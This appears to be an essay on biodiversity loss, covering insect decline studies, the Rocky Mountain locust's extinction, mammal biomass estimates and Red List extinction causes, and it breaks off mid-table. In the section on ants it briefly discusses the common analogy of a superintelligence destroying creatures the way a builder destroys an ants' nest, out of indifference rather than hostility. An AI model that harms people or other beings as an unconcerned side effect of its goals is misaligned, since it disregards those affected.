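*Genomics Reveal Population Crash and Range Contraction in Elusive Fijian Hylaeus Bees* (2026) infers that one of Fiji's native bees has declined by about 99% since Europeans colonised the islands, or by 82% on the most cautious estimate. People have cut down most of the lowland forest on Mauritius over 400 years, and surveyors have found the island's nine unique ant species only on mountaintops. *Invasions, DNA barcodes, and rapid biodiversity assessment using ants of Mauritius* suggests that these may be what is left of a much larger number. Nobody collected ants in the lowlands before loggers arrived, so that guess is almost impossible to check.

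People have also helped some ants replace others. The Argentine ant has travelled in cargo from South America to every continent except Antarctica, and it drives out native ants in many of the places it reaches. Echo Newspaper's *Invasive species driving decline in global insects* (2026) reports that insects on land are about 31% less abundant in places affected by invasive species, and that ants are among the worst-affected groups.

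### Whether insects are disappearing

*More than 75 percent decline over 27 years* (2017), by Caspar Hallmann and colleagues, made insect decline famous. Between 1989 and 2016, amateur entomologists in Germany set up tent-shaped traps in 63 nature reserves and weighed the insects they caught. The average weight of the catch fell by 76% over that period.

The study's main weakness is that most of the sites were trapped in only one year, so the trend comes largely from comparing different places. Total weight also doesn't show which species declined. In 2023 Jörg Müller and colleagues argued that unusual weather explained much of the fall, and reported that catches in 2022 were about as heavy as the early ones. Hallmann and others have disputed this analysis.

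Roel van Klink and colleagues covered a much wider range of places in *Meta-analysis reveals declines in terrestrial but increases in freshwater insect abundances* (2020), which combined 166 long-term surveys of 1,676 sites, mostly in Europe and North America. Insects on land had declined, but freshwater insects had increased, perhaps because governments had cleaned up rivers. Marion Desquilbet and colleagues objected that the data contained errors and that more freshwater insects need not mean healthier water, since some midges thrive in dirty water. Fresh water covers only a few per cent of the land, so the increase in freshwater insects doesn't come close to offsetting the decline on land.

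Two American studies from 2025 reported further declines. Collin Edwards and colleagues combined about 76,000 butterfly surveys, many by volunteers, and found 22% fewer butterflies in 2020 than in 2000. Butterflies are popular to count but are only a small part of insect life. Keith Sockman trapped flying insects in a remote mountain meadow in Colorado, where hardly anyone farms or sprays, and found that their numbers fell 6.6% a year. Sockman suspected that warmer summers were the cause, but the study covered only one meadow.

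The table converts each result to a rate per decade, as if the change had been steady.

| Insects counted | Place and period | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Flying insects, by weight | German reserves, 1989–2016 | −41% |
| Land insects | Many countries, 1925–2018 | −9% |
| Freshwater insects | Many countries, 1925–2018 | +11% |
| Butterflies | United States, 2000–2020 | −12% |
| Flying insects | One Colorado meadow, 2004–2023 | −49% |

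The two steepest declines come from the studies with the narrowest scope. Biologists may be more likely to publish a steep decline than a finding of no change, so the broader surveys are probably a better guide to what is typical.

Some recent long-term studies found no overall decline. *Stability in the face of global decline* (2026) reports that insects and related animals in one oceanic archipelago were stable over 20 years. However, the evidence from Fiji suggests that a count started centuries after people arrive may miss the worst of the damage. *Little long-term change in regional species richness of tropical butterflies* (2025) reports no lasting fall in the number of species in its region over 166 years. But a region can keep the same number of species while widespread ones replace local ones. In this study, butterflies that tolerate open country or eat many kinds of plant had become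 more common, while forest butterflies and those unique to the region had held steady or declined.

Being common isn't reliable protection either. In *Disproportionate declines of formerly abundant species underlie insect loss* (2023), van Klink and colleagues examined 923 sites and found that the species that had been most abundant at the start declined most. Some of that would happen by chance, because the most abundant species in the first year has often just had a good year, but the pattern remained after they corrected for this. They caution that the finding applies only to places where insects have been monitored over time.

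Few of these declines have ended in a recorded extinction, partly because few people have checked. Wiens and Saban found that only four of the 2,532 insect genera (groups of closely related species) on the Red List have died out since 1500, and all four lived only on islands. The Red List covers just 3% of the genera of insects and their relatives. The University of Reading's *Some insects are declining* describes how Rob Cooke and colleagues want to fill such gaps by combining surveys with other evidence, including experts' judgement.

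### The Rocky Mountain locust

The Rocky Mountain locust was a grasshopper of western North America. In most years it was fairly scarce, but when drought crowded the insects together they grew longer wings and flew off in swarms. One swarm took five days to pass over Plattsmouth, Nebraska, in the summer of 1875. Albert Child, a doctor who kept weather records, timed the insects as they flew past and telegraphed nearby towns to find out how wide the swarm was. He calculated that it was 1,800 miles long and at least 110 miles wide.

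The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood, writing in High Country News (2003), put the swarm at 10 billion locusts. That must be far too low, because a swarm with one locust for every 50 square metres could not have blotted out the sun, as this one did. Serlin and Lockwood (2007), in *Days of the Locust*, give 3.5 trillion, or about seven per square metre. Even this figure depends on Child's assumption that the swarm was equally wide for all five days.

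The locust swarms of the 1870s destroyed about $200 million worth of crops, and soldiers handed out food and blankets to ruined families. Farmers fought the locusts with fire, flooding and dynamite, and had horses drag pans of poison or fuel across the fields to catch them as they jumped. An 1877 Nebraska law required everyone between 16 and 60 to spend at least two days killing newly hatched locusts or pay a $10 fine. Missouri paid a dollar a bushel for locusts in March but only ten cents in June, presumably because the young locusts collected in March were tiny and a bushel held far more of them.

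According to Lockwood, none of this made much difference to an insect that numbered in the billions, but by the 1880s the great swarms had stopped. In 1902 an entomologist on the Canadian prairie caught what many accounts call the last living specimen, although another collector reported three from Colorado in 1904. Some entomologists suspected that the locust was only the swarming form of a grasshopper that still exists, in which case the species had not died out. The IUCN treats it as a separate species and declared it extinct in 2014.

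Lockwood thinks farmers wiped out the Rocky Mountain locust without knowing it. Between outbreaks, the locusts retreated to river valleys in Wyoming and Montana and laid their eggs in the soil there. Estimates of the size of this permanent breeding ground range from 3 to 3,000 square miles, a tiny area for an insect whose swarms reached from Canada to Mexico. Settlers wanted the same valleys because they were the best farmland. They ploughed and irrigated the ground, grazed cattle and sheep along the streams, and removed the beavers whose dams got in the way. Grasshopper eggs often fail to hatch in ploughed soil.

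The idea came to Lockwood while he was preparing a lecture on the monarch butterfly, which spreads across North America in summer but winters in a few patches of Mexican forest. A logging crew could destroy those patches in weeks. The locust was also confined to a small area when its numbers were low, and a few thousand farmers with horse-drawn ploughs happened to settle there during one of those periods.

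Earlier entomologists had blamed the locust's extinction on the loss of the bison, changes in the climate, or the end of the fires that Native Americans used to set on the prairie. Lockwood's team searched Wyoming's Knife Point Glacier and recovered 130 nearly whole locusts from a swarm that had landed on the ice in the early 1600s. Layers in the ice showed that locusts had been swarming and crashing for centuries before the settlers came. Since crashes were normal, an explanation of the extinction has to show why the locust didn't recover from the last one.

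Ploughing and grazing explain that well, but the evidence is circumstantial. Nobody surveyed the valleys while the locusts were disappearing, and nobody knows how many eggs the ploughs destroyed. *Insights into the neutral and adaptive processes shaping the spatial distribution* (2020), a paper on a different locust, still calls the extinction inexplicable. Even so, Lockwood's explanation is the most widely accepted, and it is the only one of the four that accounts for how so few people could have wiped out so many insects so quickly.

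If this explanation is right, farmers' hatred of the locust had almost nothing to do with its extinction. They were as hostile to it as people have ever been to an insect, and would have been much better off if it had never existed. But they attacked it mainly on the plains, where the locusts that hatched after a swarm usually dwindled within a few generations anyway. The settlers who destroyed its breeding grounds were trying to grow hay and feed cattle, and Lockwood calls this only complete elimination of a farm pest "a complete accident". Some farmers did plough to kill eggs, so hostility may have played a small part.

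People's hostility to the locusts would probably have mattered if anyone had found the last few. When Lockwood searched the valleys near Yellowstone in the 1990s, he wondered whether officials would order any survivors destroyed. The US Endangered Species Act exempts insects that are serious pests. People who are indifferent to a species can sometimes be persuaded to save it if doing so requires little of them, but a Nebraska farmer in 1880 is very unlikely to have given up a field to save locusts.

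### Which ants people hate

People do hate some ants. In 1957 the US Department of Agriculture began a campaign to eradicate the red imported fire ant, a stinging South American species that had arrived by ship and spread through the southern states. Aircraft scattered poison over huge areas for about twenty years, killing birds and other wildlife. The poison also killed native ants, and fire ants were often the first to recolonise the empty ground. Wilson called the campaign "the Vietnam of entomology". Fire ants now occupy far more land than when it began.

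Most people do not dislike most of the 15,700 named species and subspecies of ant. A superintelligence is often compared to a builder who destroys an ants' nest because it is in the way of a road. The comparison is accurate about motive, because the builder need not dislike the ants, and about the local result, because the colony dies anyway. But the road does not endanger the species. Common ants nest in the verge, the next field and often the pavement itself, and new queens soon fly in.

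Ants have survived people's indifference because people use only part of the land and many ants can live on the land people use. Once somebody clears Fiji's mountain forests, the ants that lived there have no unused forest left and cannot live on the cleared land.

The Xerces blue, a butterfly, fits the comparison better than any common ant. It lived on San Francisco's sand dunes, which builders covered with streets and houses as the city grew. Its caterpillars probably relied on native ants for protection, and invading Argentine ants may have driven those ants out. Nobody has seen the butterfly since the early 1940s. Some biologists thought it might have been just a local population of a species that survives elsewhere, but Grewe, Kronforst and colleagues sequenced DNA from a 93-year-old specimen and concluded that the Xerces blue was a separate species (*Museum genomics reveals the Xerces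 blue butterfly*, 2021).

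## Livestock, people and wild animals compared by weight

Most large wild mammals cope much worse than common ants on land that people use, and farmers have filled a lot of that land with cattle, sheep and pigs. People and domestic animals now make up about 95% of the weight of all living mammals. Cattle alone weigh about seven times as much as every wild mammal put together, whales included. Biologists call the combined mass of all living members of a group its biomass.

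The best-known figure, that wild mammals are only 4% of mammal biomass, comes from Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*. They measured biomass in tonnes of carbon. A mammal is about two-thirds water, and carbon is about half of the rest, so its live weight is roughly six times the carbon in it. They put wild mammals at 7 million tonnes of carbon, people at 60 million and livestock at 100 million, which gives

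$$\frac{7}{7 + 60 + 100} \approx 4\%$$

*The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) gives a more detailed estimate in live weight. The table combines its figures for mammals with the 2018 figures for birds.

| Group | Best estimate (million tonnes) | Range, or other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock (mammals) | 630 | 600 in the 2018 study |
| People | 390 | 360 in 2018, 430 in a 2025 study |
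| Wild marine mammals | 40 | 20–80 |
| Wild land mammals | 20 | 13–38 |
| Poultry | 30 | 30–33 |
| Wild birds | 11 | 3–24 |

On these figures, wild mammals are between 5 and 6% of the total. The share would be 3% if both wild estimates were at the bottom of their ranges and 10% if both were at the top. The rise from 4% comes mostly from a higher estimate for marine mammals, which the 2018 study had put at the equivalent of 24 million tonnes, so it is not evidence of a recovery.

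### Weighing animals that nobody has counted

The total weight of people and livestock is easy to estimate. Greenspoon and colleagues multiplied the United Nations' population figure by 50 kilograms, an average that includes children. Governments count farm animals because they are worth money, and standard tables give the typical weight of a cow or a sheep in each region.

Greenspoon and colleagues found estimates of the world population for only 392 species of wild land mammal, about 6% of the total. Nearly all the estimates came from the Red List. These species include many of the largest and best studied, and together they weigh about 12 million tonnes. White-tailed deer have the largest total weight of any wild land mammal, at 2.7 million tonnes, with about 45 million deer averaging 60 kilograms each.

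The other 10 million tonnes belong to 4,413 species without a reported total. For each of these species the calculation is

$$\text{biomass} = \text{density} \times \text{range} \times \text{average body mass}$$

A statistical model predicts each species' density (the number of animals per square kilometre) from traits such as its body mass, diet, Red List category and range size. The model was fitted to data on the 392 species. Greenspoon and colleagues calculated the range as the area on the Red List's map minus any habitat that doesn't suit the species. They assumed that 40% of the animals are young and weigh half as much as an adult, so the average animal weighs 80% as much as an adult.

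Estimating population density is the weakest step. When Greenspoon and colleagues tested the model on species they had not used to fit it, its predictions were typically wrong by a factor of five or six. For mammals under a kilogram, they used a simpler model that was typically wrong by a factor of ten.

Errors like these don't cancel out when one adds up the species. Suppose the model predicts 10 tonnes for each of two species, and is five times too low for one and five times too high for the other. The true total is 50 plus 2, or 52 tonnes, and the model gives 20. To correct for this, Greenspoon and colleagues raised every prediction using the formula

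$$E(x) = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$$

where $\mu$ is the logarithm of the predicted density and $\sigma$ is the model's typical error on the same scale. With their values of $\sigma$, 1.7 and 2.3, the correction multiplies the predictions by about 4 for larger mammals and about 14 for small ones. It is a standard correction, but it means that most of the 10 million tonnes comes from an allowance for the model's own errors. Without it, the uncounted species would weigh less than 3 million tonnes.

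In *The most abundant mammals on Earth*, the ecologist James Clark (2023) expected the errors to be "massive" and thought they were unlikely to cancel out in a global total. Even the reported totals mix very different kinds of evidence. For the African savanna elephant, one of the best-known animals on the list, they include aerial counts, dung counts and what one IUCN report that Clark quotes calls "guesses".

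Other critics thought the estimate was far too low. They suggested multiplying the densities biologists had measured in the field by the area of each species' range, which gave 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that this method gives around 500 million eastern grey kangaroos, or 20 for every Australian, while the expert estimate is about 20 million. For the blue wildebeest, which biologists have counted for decades, the method gives ten times the accepted number.

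Field densities tend to be high because biologists usually study an animal where it is plentiful. For example, *Biomass distribution of sympatric mammals in a European temperate forest* estimated that ten mammal species in one forest weighed 1.38 tonnes per square kilometre. If all of Europe held as much, those ten species would weigh about 14 million tonnes, nearly two-thirds of the estimate for all wild land mammals in the world. Much of Europe is farmland, towns and bare mountain, so the true figure must be much lower.

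The reply is convincing about large, well-monitored animals, which make up most of the weight, but it doesn't help much with bats and rodents, which hardly anyone counts. Even if wild land mammals weighed 55 million tonnes, all wild mammals would still make up less than a tenth of the total.

The figure for wild birds is less certain. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), Bar-On and colleagues took the geometric mean of two estimates, $\sqrt{24 \times 5} \approx 11$ million tonnes. The first multiplied about 300 billion birds by an average of 80 grams, which gives 24 million tonnes. The second extrapolated from the densities of about 900 species and gave 5 million. Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, use only about 3 million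 tonnes. Poultry outweigh wild birds on any of these estimates, but the margin is uncertain, ranging from a quarter more on the highest estimate to ten times as much on the lowest.

### Four per cent of what

Wild mammals almost certainly outnumber people and livestock combined, though people often repeat the 4% figure as if it meant that only 4% of mammals, or even of animals, are wild. Species that weigh less than a kilogram make up over 95% of wild land mammals but only a fifth of their biomass, or a little over 4 million tonnes. If these small mammals weigh 50 grams on average, which is only a guess, there are nearly 90 billion of them, compared with about 8 billion people and several billion livestock.

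There are about 6,400 known species of wild land mammal, and people have domesticated a few dozen at most.

The figure also leaves out every animal that isn't a mammal. Bar-On and colleagues estimated that all animals together contain about 2 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly in fish and in arthropods, the group that includes insects and crustaceans. People and livestock account for less than a tenth of that, and ants alone probably contain more carbon than wild mammals and birds.

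Biomass is a poor guide to extinction because rare species add almost nothing to the total. The ten or so remaining vaquitas together weigh about as much as one cow. Ten species make up around 40% of the biomass of wild land mammals, so a rise in the number of deer in North America could hide the loss of a hundred rare species elsewhere. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in Poland in 1627, but the world's cattle now weigh about 420 million tonnes.

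### The change since 1850

Greenspoon and others have since reconstructed the biomass of mammals back to 1850. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) gives the main results, and Our World in Data gives the 1850 figure for wild land mammals. All figures are in millions of tonnes.

| Group | 1850 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | 50 | 20 |
| Wild marine mammals | 130 | 40 |
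| People and domestic mammals | 200 | 1,100 |
| Wild share of the total | about half | 5% |

The total weight of wild mammals fell by about 120 million tonnes, while that of people and domestic mammals rose by about 900 million. This growth did more to reduce wild mammals' share of the total weight than the loss of wild mammals did. Growth alone would have reduced the share to 14%, and the loss of wild mammals alone would have reduced it to 23%.

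Livestock probably account for more of that growth than people do. Around 1.25 billion people were alive in 1850, and at 50 kilograms each they would have weighed about 60 million tonnes. That leaves about 140 million tonnes for domestic mammals. Since then, domestic mammals have gained roughly 500 million tonnes and people about 350 million.

Three-quarters of the loss of wild mammals by weight was at sea, and whalers caused most of that loss. Elephants account for almost two-thirds of the estimated loss on land. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science, African elephants in 1850 together weighed some 20 million tonnes, about as much as all wild land mammals do today. African savanna elephants, which are most of those left, now weigh 1.3 million tonnes in total. Ivory hunters killed a great many elephants, but farmers also took much of their habitat.

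By weight, then, harvest looks like the main way people have reduced wild mammals since 1850, but the method favours that result. Historians can reconstruct whale numbers from companies' catch records, whereas nobody recorded the animals that disappeared when a farmer ploughed up a valley. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) reports that when a land species had no historical records, the researchers assumed that its biomass had not changed since 1850. Many of those species have certainly lost habitat, so the reconstruction probably understates the decline on land.

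Biomass loss is a poor guide to extinction at sea, too. Marine mammals have lost about 70% of their biomass since 1850 but only about 2% of their species, according to Nautilus.

Earlier totals are much less certain. Bar-On and colleagues used an estimate of about 120 million tonnes for wild land mammals before people spread across the world. If that is right, more than two-thirds of the loss on land had already happened by 1850. They warned that such values are very hard to estimate, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that journalists and campaigners have largely ignored the uncertainty.

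### Where the extra weight came from

Land mammals now weigh about nine times as much in total as they did in that early estimate, so livestock have not just replaced wild animals tonne for tonne. People have also increased the supply of food by clearing forest for pasture and crops, breeding plants that put more of their growth into edible parts, and using fossil fuels to make fertiliser. Bar-On and colleagues report that the world's plant biomass has fallen by about half since civilisation began, but much of the loss was wood, which cattle can't eat. Livestock production now occupies more than a quarter of the world's land, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*.

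The biomass figures are good evidence that people have redirected land and plant growth to animals they have a use for. A rancher who fences a plain for cattle wants the grass, and if antelope starve, that is usually a side effect. He may not like the cattle any more than the antelope. Colin Clark's hypothetical whale owner would spare a herd only while it was a good investment, and cattle have been a good investment for thousands of years.

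The effect of hostility is harder to see in the biomass totals. White-tailed deer and wild boar have the largest total biomass of any wild land mammals, though people in some places regularly cull both as pests. Greenspoon and colleagues suggest that several kinds of deer have benefited from the decline of wolves and other predators, which farmers often killed out of hostility.

These totals don't show what killed a particular species. The total weight of marine mammals would have fallen just as much if a disease had killed them, but whalers' catch records show that hunting was the cause. A large share of the world's biomass also doesn't mean that an animal lives well. Domestic pigs together weigh about as much as all marine mammals, and many spend their lives in crowded sheds. Breeders have made meat chickens grow so fast that many have trouble walking, and the extra flesh adds to the poultry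 total.

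## What caused the extinctions recorded since 1500

Invasive species have contributed to more of the extinctions on the Red List than any other driver, and hunting comes second. But assessors have named no cause for nearly half of the extinct species and several causes for many of the others, so recent estimates of the share due to invasive species range from 9% to 63%, depending on how researchers count.

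### How assessors assign a cause

The IUCN gives its assessors a standard list of 12 broad kinds of threat, and they can name as many as they think apply to a species. One of these, "biological resource use", covers hunting, fishing, gathering plants and logging. Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues (2012) applied the scheme to birds in *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions at the Species and Subspecies Level*. They called a threat primary if it probably caused most of the decline, and secondary if it caused 10–49% of it. Hardly anyone measured such percentages while the birds were dying out. For older extinctions, the researchers sometimes inferred the cause from what was killing other birds in the same place, or from which threats arrived before the bird disappeared.

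These are sensible guesses, but they aren't independent evidence. If an assessor blames rats for a bird's extinction because rats killed off neighbouring species, adding that bird to the total for rats provides no new evidence about rats.

Extinction totals can also include cases based on a disputed theory. According to *Alien versus native species as drivers of recent extinctions* (Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi, 2019), the Red List entry for Steller's sea cow names the purple sea urchin as one of the causes. The theory is that after hunters killed the otters, urchins destroyed the sea cow's kelp. Biologists still disagree about this, but the paper counts the sea cow among 28 extinctions involving a native species.

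The estimates also depend on how carefully researchers read the entries. In 2004 Jessica Gurevitch and Dianna Padilla linked invasive species to only 2% of extinctions. Miguel Clavero and Emili García-Berthou then rechecked the causes species by species and got 25%, as Peh and Bird recount.

### How the counting rule changes the answer

Bellard, Cassey and Blackburn (2016), in *Alien species as a driver of recent extinctions*, used the Red List to compare the causes of extinction in plants, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Invasive species were the second most common cause across the five groups, after hunting and harvesting, but the most common among vertebrates alone.

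Three years later, Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi repeated the analysis with newer data and included all the other animals. Invasive species were now the most common cause for both animals and plants. The Wildlife Society's *Invasives are the primary cause of global extinctions in past five centuries* reports that this surprised the researchers, who had expected it to be habitat destruction. It also gives the number of extinct species as 953, but the researchers' paper gives 935, which includes species that survive only in captivity or cultivation.

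The assessors had listed no cause for 461 of the 935 species. The table shows how much including those species changes the percentages. The figures for hunting and harvesting combine the paper's separate percentages for animals and plants.

| Listed cause | Species | Share of all 935 | Share of the 474 with a listed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive species, alone or with other causes | 300 | 32% | 63% |
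| Invasive species alone | 126 | 13% | 27% |
| Hunting and harvesting, alone or with other causes | 183 | 20% | 39% |

The 32% figure is right only if invasive species played no part in any of the unexplained extinctions. Using 63% instead means assuming that the unexplained extinctions had the same mix of causes as the others, which is doubtful too. An introduced snake or snail is easier to identify as a cause than the gradual clearing of a forest, so assessors may have left the cause blank more often where habitat loss was to blame.

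Peh and Bird used a stricter rule, attributing an extinction to invasive species alone only if this was confirmed or highly likely according to the Red List. Eighty-four species met this test, 9% of the 981 listed as extinct or extinct in the wild in October 2023. Invasive species were certainly one of several causes in another 13%, probably in 10% and possibly in 3%.

Peh and Bird's count of 84 is well below the 126 that Blackburn and colleagues counted on an older and slightly shorter list. Peh and Bird's stricter rule probably explains most of the difference. They found 338 extinct species with invaders among the listed threats, but examined only 200 as cases with several causes. Subtracting those 200 and the 84 leaves 54 species. If the only listed threat to these was an uncertain invader, adding them to the 84 gives 138, which is close to 126.

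Peh and Bird attribute the remaining 66% of extinctions to factors unrelated to invasive species. This is misleading, because they seem to have counted every species whose listed threats don't include invaders, even those with no listed threats. If assessors left the cause blank as often in 2023 as in 2017, about 480 of the 981 species had no listed cause, and only about 16% of the 981 are known to have died out from factors unrelated to invasive species.

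So invasive species can have played a part in at least a third of extinctions while being the certain and only cause of fewer than a tenth. The lower figure is a poor guide to how many species would still be alive without them. Suppose hunters reduce an island bird to a few hundred, and cats then eat the rest. The bird might have survived either the hunting or the cats alone. Both were necessary for the extinction, so neither was the one "real" cause, and a better database would not change that.

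This overlap is especially common in birds, whose extinctions are the best documented. Szabo and colleagues attributed 58% of the extinctions to invasive species, 52% to hunting and 15% to farming, a total above 100% because some species had more than one cause. Invasive species were the main cause on remote oceanic islands, hunting on islands close to a continent, and farming on the continents.

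Szabo and colleagues also studied extinct subspecies, which are local forms of a species. Hunting contributed to only 19% of those losses and farming to 32%. More of the subspecies lived on continents, which probably explains part of the difference. A researcher who counts lost subspecies as extinctions will find hunting much less important.

### Islands, continents and the peak a century ago

*Unpacking the extinction crisis* (2025), by Kristen Saban and John Wiens, covers 912 extinct plants and animals. In *Extinctions and Optimism* (2025), Anthony attributes more than two-thirds of the losses to habitat loss and invasive species together, and calls knowledge of individual cases "spotty".

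Mongabay reports that nearly two-thirds of the 912 species lived only on islands, and that almost a quarter of those were Hawaiian. Zhang and colleagues put the islands' share of recorded extinctions at about 70%, although islands make up less than 7% of the world's land. Invasive species were the most frequent cause of extinction on islands, and habitat loss was the most frequent on continents. Three-quarters of the continental extinctions were in fresh water, where a lake or a spring confines its animals much as an island does. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022), in *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, give the example of freshwater snails that live in a single spring, where one farmer's pump could presumably kill them all.

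Saban and Wiens found that extinctions became more frequent over the five centuries overall but have generally slowed in the past hundred years. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) reports that extinctions of plants, land vertebrates and arthropods peaked about a century ago. Extinctions from habitat destruction have increased over time, while those from invasive species and overharvesting have decreased. Mongabay lists climate change among the rising causes, but Stolte reports no evidence that extinctions from climate change increased over the past 200 years. Wiens warns against projecting any of these patterns into the future, because most threatened species now live on continents and face habitat loss.

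Wiens and Saban found a similar pattern among genera. They counted 102 genera that have died out since 1500, out of 22,760 with at least one species on the Red List. Of the extinct genera, 76% lived only on islands, although only about 20% of plant and animal species do. The worst decades were the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s.

They were responding to Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich, who had argued that the loss of genera was accelerating rapidly and threatened civilisation. Ceballos and Ehrlich had looked only at land vertebrates and plotted the running total of lost genera, which can never go down. More than half of the 102 lost genera were birds or mammals, partly because biologists divide these groups into smaller genera. A typical bird or mammal genus has fewer than five species, compared with more than 14 for amphibians, so losing one species is more likely to eliminate the genus.

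The slowdown is less certain than the concentration on islands. Butler Nature's *What a new analysis of extinction data tells us about the state* (2025) notes that Saban and Wiens dated extinctions mainly by when people last saw each species. That is reasonable for a bird that many people were looking for, but a beetle collected once in 1895 and not searched for again until 1980 may be counted as lost in the 1890s. Some of the peak may therefore reflect how active collectors were at the time.

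Szabo and colleagues, by contrast, found that extinctions of bird species peaked in the early twentieth century, fell until mid-century, then rose again because losses on continents increased. They included birds that were only possibly extinct, and where no extinction date had been published, they usually used the midpoint between the last sighting and the first failed search. Both choices make the extinctions look more recent overall.

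Wiens and Saban offer several reasons why losses of genera might have slowed. Conservationists have saved some birds and mammals, and many of the most vulnerable island species had already died out. Assessors are also slow to declare an extinction. That delay can hardly explain a fall that began a century ago, but it may explain some of the low numbers since the 1980s. When Wiens and Saban looked separately at 37 genera that were only possibly extinct, they found the highest rate in the 1960s.

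### Extinctions nobody recorded

The Red List had 882 extinct species in 2020, not counting those that survive only in captivity or cultivation. By June 2024 the total was 989 with those species included. The IUCN had labelled another 986 species as possibly extinct by 2020, and including them would roughly double the 2020 total. Cowie and colleagues attribute much of the IUCN's caution about declaring extinctions to what biologists call the Romeo Error, which is giving up a species for dead while it is still alive. Conservationists may stop protecting a species once it is declared extinct, so assessors have good reason to wait. The last reliable sighting of the Eskimo curlew, a wading bird, was in 1963, but the IUCN had still not declared it extinct when Cowie and colleagues wrote.

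Even some well-known vertebrate losses are mostly missing from the Red List. Peh and Bird mention about 300 species of cichlid fish that disappeared from Lake Victoria after people introduced the Nile perch, a large predator, although pollution and overfishing also contributed. The Red List includes only about 100 extinct species of ray-finned fish worldwide. Biologists have since found some of the cichlids alive, and they had never formally named many of the others.

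The gap is far larger for invertebrates. By 2020 assessors had evaluated only 1.6% of known species, and they lacked the information to classify more than a quarter of those. Cowie and colleagues therefore used a different method, drawing on earlier work in which they and others had picked 200 land snail species at random from the world list and asked specialists what had become of each. The answers implied that between 10% and 17% of all land snail species had died out since about 1500.

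They then applied that rate to every other kind of organism outside the sea. About three-quarters of the roughly 2 million known species live on land or in fresh water, and recorded extinctions at sea are negligible, so the lower estimate is

$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 0.75 \times 0.10 = 150{,}000$$

Using 17% instead gives about 260,000. These figures cover only species that biologists have named. Any species that died out before being named, which Wiens and Saban call "dark extinctions", would add to these totals.

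A random sample improves on the Red List, whose assessors tend to choose species that are well known or in trouble. Snails are also unusually good evidence, because an empty shell can last for years after the animal dies. On Rurutu, an island in French Polynesia, searchers found shells of 19 species that had lived only there, all from one snail family, but no living animals. The Red List also misses many mollusc extinctions that specialists know about. It listed 299 in 2020, while Cowie and colleagues had counted 638 by 2017.

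The weak step is extrapolating from snails to everything else, which Cowie and colleagues themselves call "a bold assumption". Most land snails can't travel far, and many live on a single island. Officials also spread a predator that specialises in eating them, the rosy wolfsnail, which Blackburn and colleagues report is thought to have caused at least 134 snail extinctions. Nobody has released anything comparable against beetles. The sample is also small. If 20 of 200 snail species are extinct, chance alone makes the true rate uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

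Specialists may also have been too quick to judge some snails extinct. About 30% of the sampled species were known only from their original description, and many "lost" species can turn up when specialists check other collections, as botanists found with the plants of Centinela.

Wiens and Saban doubt that insects have suffered nearly as much. They found 32 insect genera in which the only species on the Red List was extinct, although each genus had other species still alive. This suggests that assessors have favoured extinct insects when choosing which species to assess. If so, the low number of recorded insect extinctions is less of an underestimate than it looks. But their evidence for low losses comes mostly from counts of extinct genera. A genus with 50 species can lose 49 without being counted, so the rarity of extinct genera is weak evidence against large losses of species.

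A more cautious estimate would assume that insects have died out at the same rate as birds and mammals, which have lost 1.5% of their species. Cowie and colleagues calculate that this would still mean around 15,000 lost insect species. That seems more plausible than 150,000 losses overall, though birds and mammals may be no better than snails as a guide to beetle extinctions. Thousands or tens of thousands of named species have probably been lost since 1500, and the Red List's total is best read as a minimum.

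### Hunting, side effects and hostility

Blackburn and colleagues' counts allow a rough division of the recorded extinctions by motive. Hunting and harvesting contributed to 183 of the 935, but invasive species also contributed to about 87 of those, leaving about 96 without them. Hunting and harvesting account for about 10% of the total if they were decisive only in those 96, and 39% if they were decisive in all 183 and in the same proportion of unexplained extinctions as explained ones.

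Nearly all the others were side effects, so side effects account for roughly 60 to 90% of the extinctions. People who let rats ashore or drained a spring gained nothing from the loss of the native species. The true figure may be towards the upper end, because the IUCN's category for hunting and harvesting includes logging. If a bird species dies out because loggers felled its nesting trees, its extinction is a side effect of the logging.

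The same category also includes persecution, the IUCN's term for killing animals as pests, so the harvest figures don't separate hostility from other motives for killing. The thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, is the best-known case. Tasmania's government paid more than 2,000 bounties for dead thylacines between 1888 and 1909 because farmers blamed them for killing sheep, and the last known one died in Hobart's zoo in 1936. Sheep farmers also poisoned the Falkland Islands wolf, and goat herders on a Mexican island killed off most of the Guadalupe caracara, a bird of prey. But fur traders also hunted the wolf, and a collector shot most of the last caracaras, so persecution was not the only cause of either extinction.

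Nobody seems to have published a count of extinctions caused mainly by hostility. The well-documented ones probably number about ten, or 1% of the total. Even if there were five times as many, hostility would account for only about 5%, and most of those would be extinctions otherwise attributed to harvest.

Including unrecorded extinctions would further raise the share that were side effects, because most of the missing species are small invertebrates that few people had reason to hunt or exterminate. If just 10,000 of them have died out as side effects, the share due to harvest falls below 4%, even using the highest estimate for the recorded species.

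## What threatens species now, and how decline differs from extinction

Invasive species contributed to more of the recorded extinctions since 1500 than any other cause, but farming and logging endanger more of the species alive today. The change is partly real and partly a result of how researchers classify threats, since most rankings put logging in the same category as hunting and fishing. The best-known figure for the state of wildlife, a 73% fall since 1970, is the average change in the size of monitored populations, so it doesn't mean that 73% of species or animals have been lost.

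### Comparing drivers head to head

A threat can look important merely because many biologists study it. Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, reduced this problem by using only studies that had compared at least two of the five drivers. They screened 45,162 studies, found 163 with suitable comparisons and used 154 of them for their overall ranking. They scored each driver by comparing it with the others in pairs. A driver would score 4 if it ranked above the other four in every comparison, and 0 if it always ranked below them. The figures in brackets are 95% ranges.

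| Driver | Score |
|---|---|
| Land or sea use change | 2.83 (2.32–3.09) |
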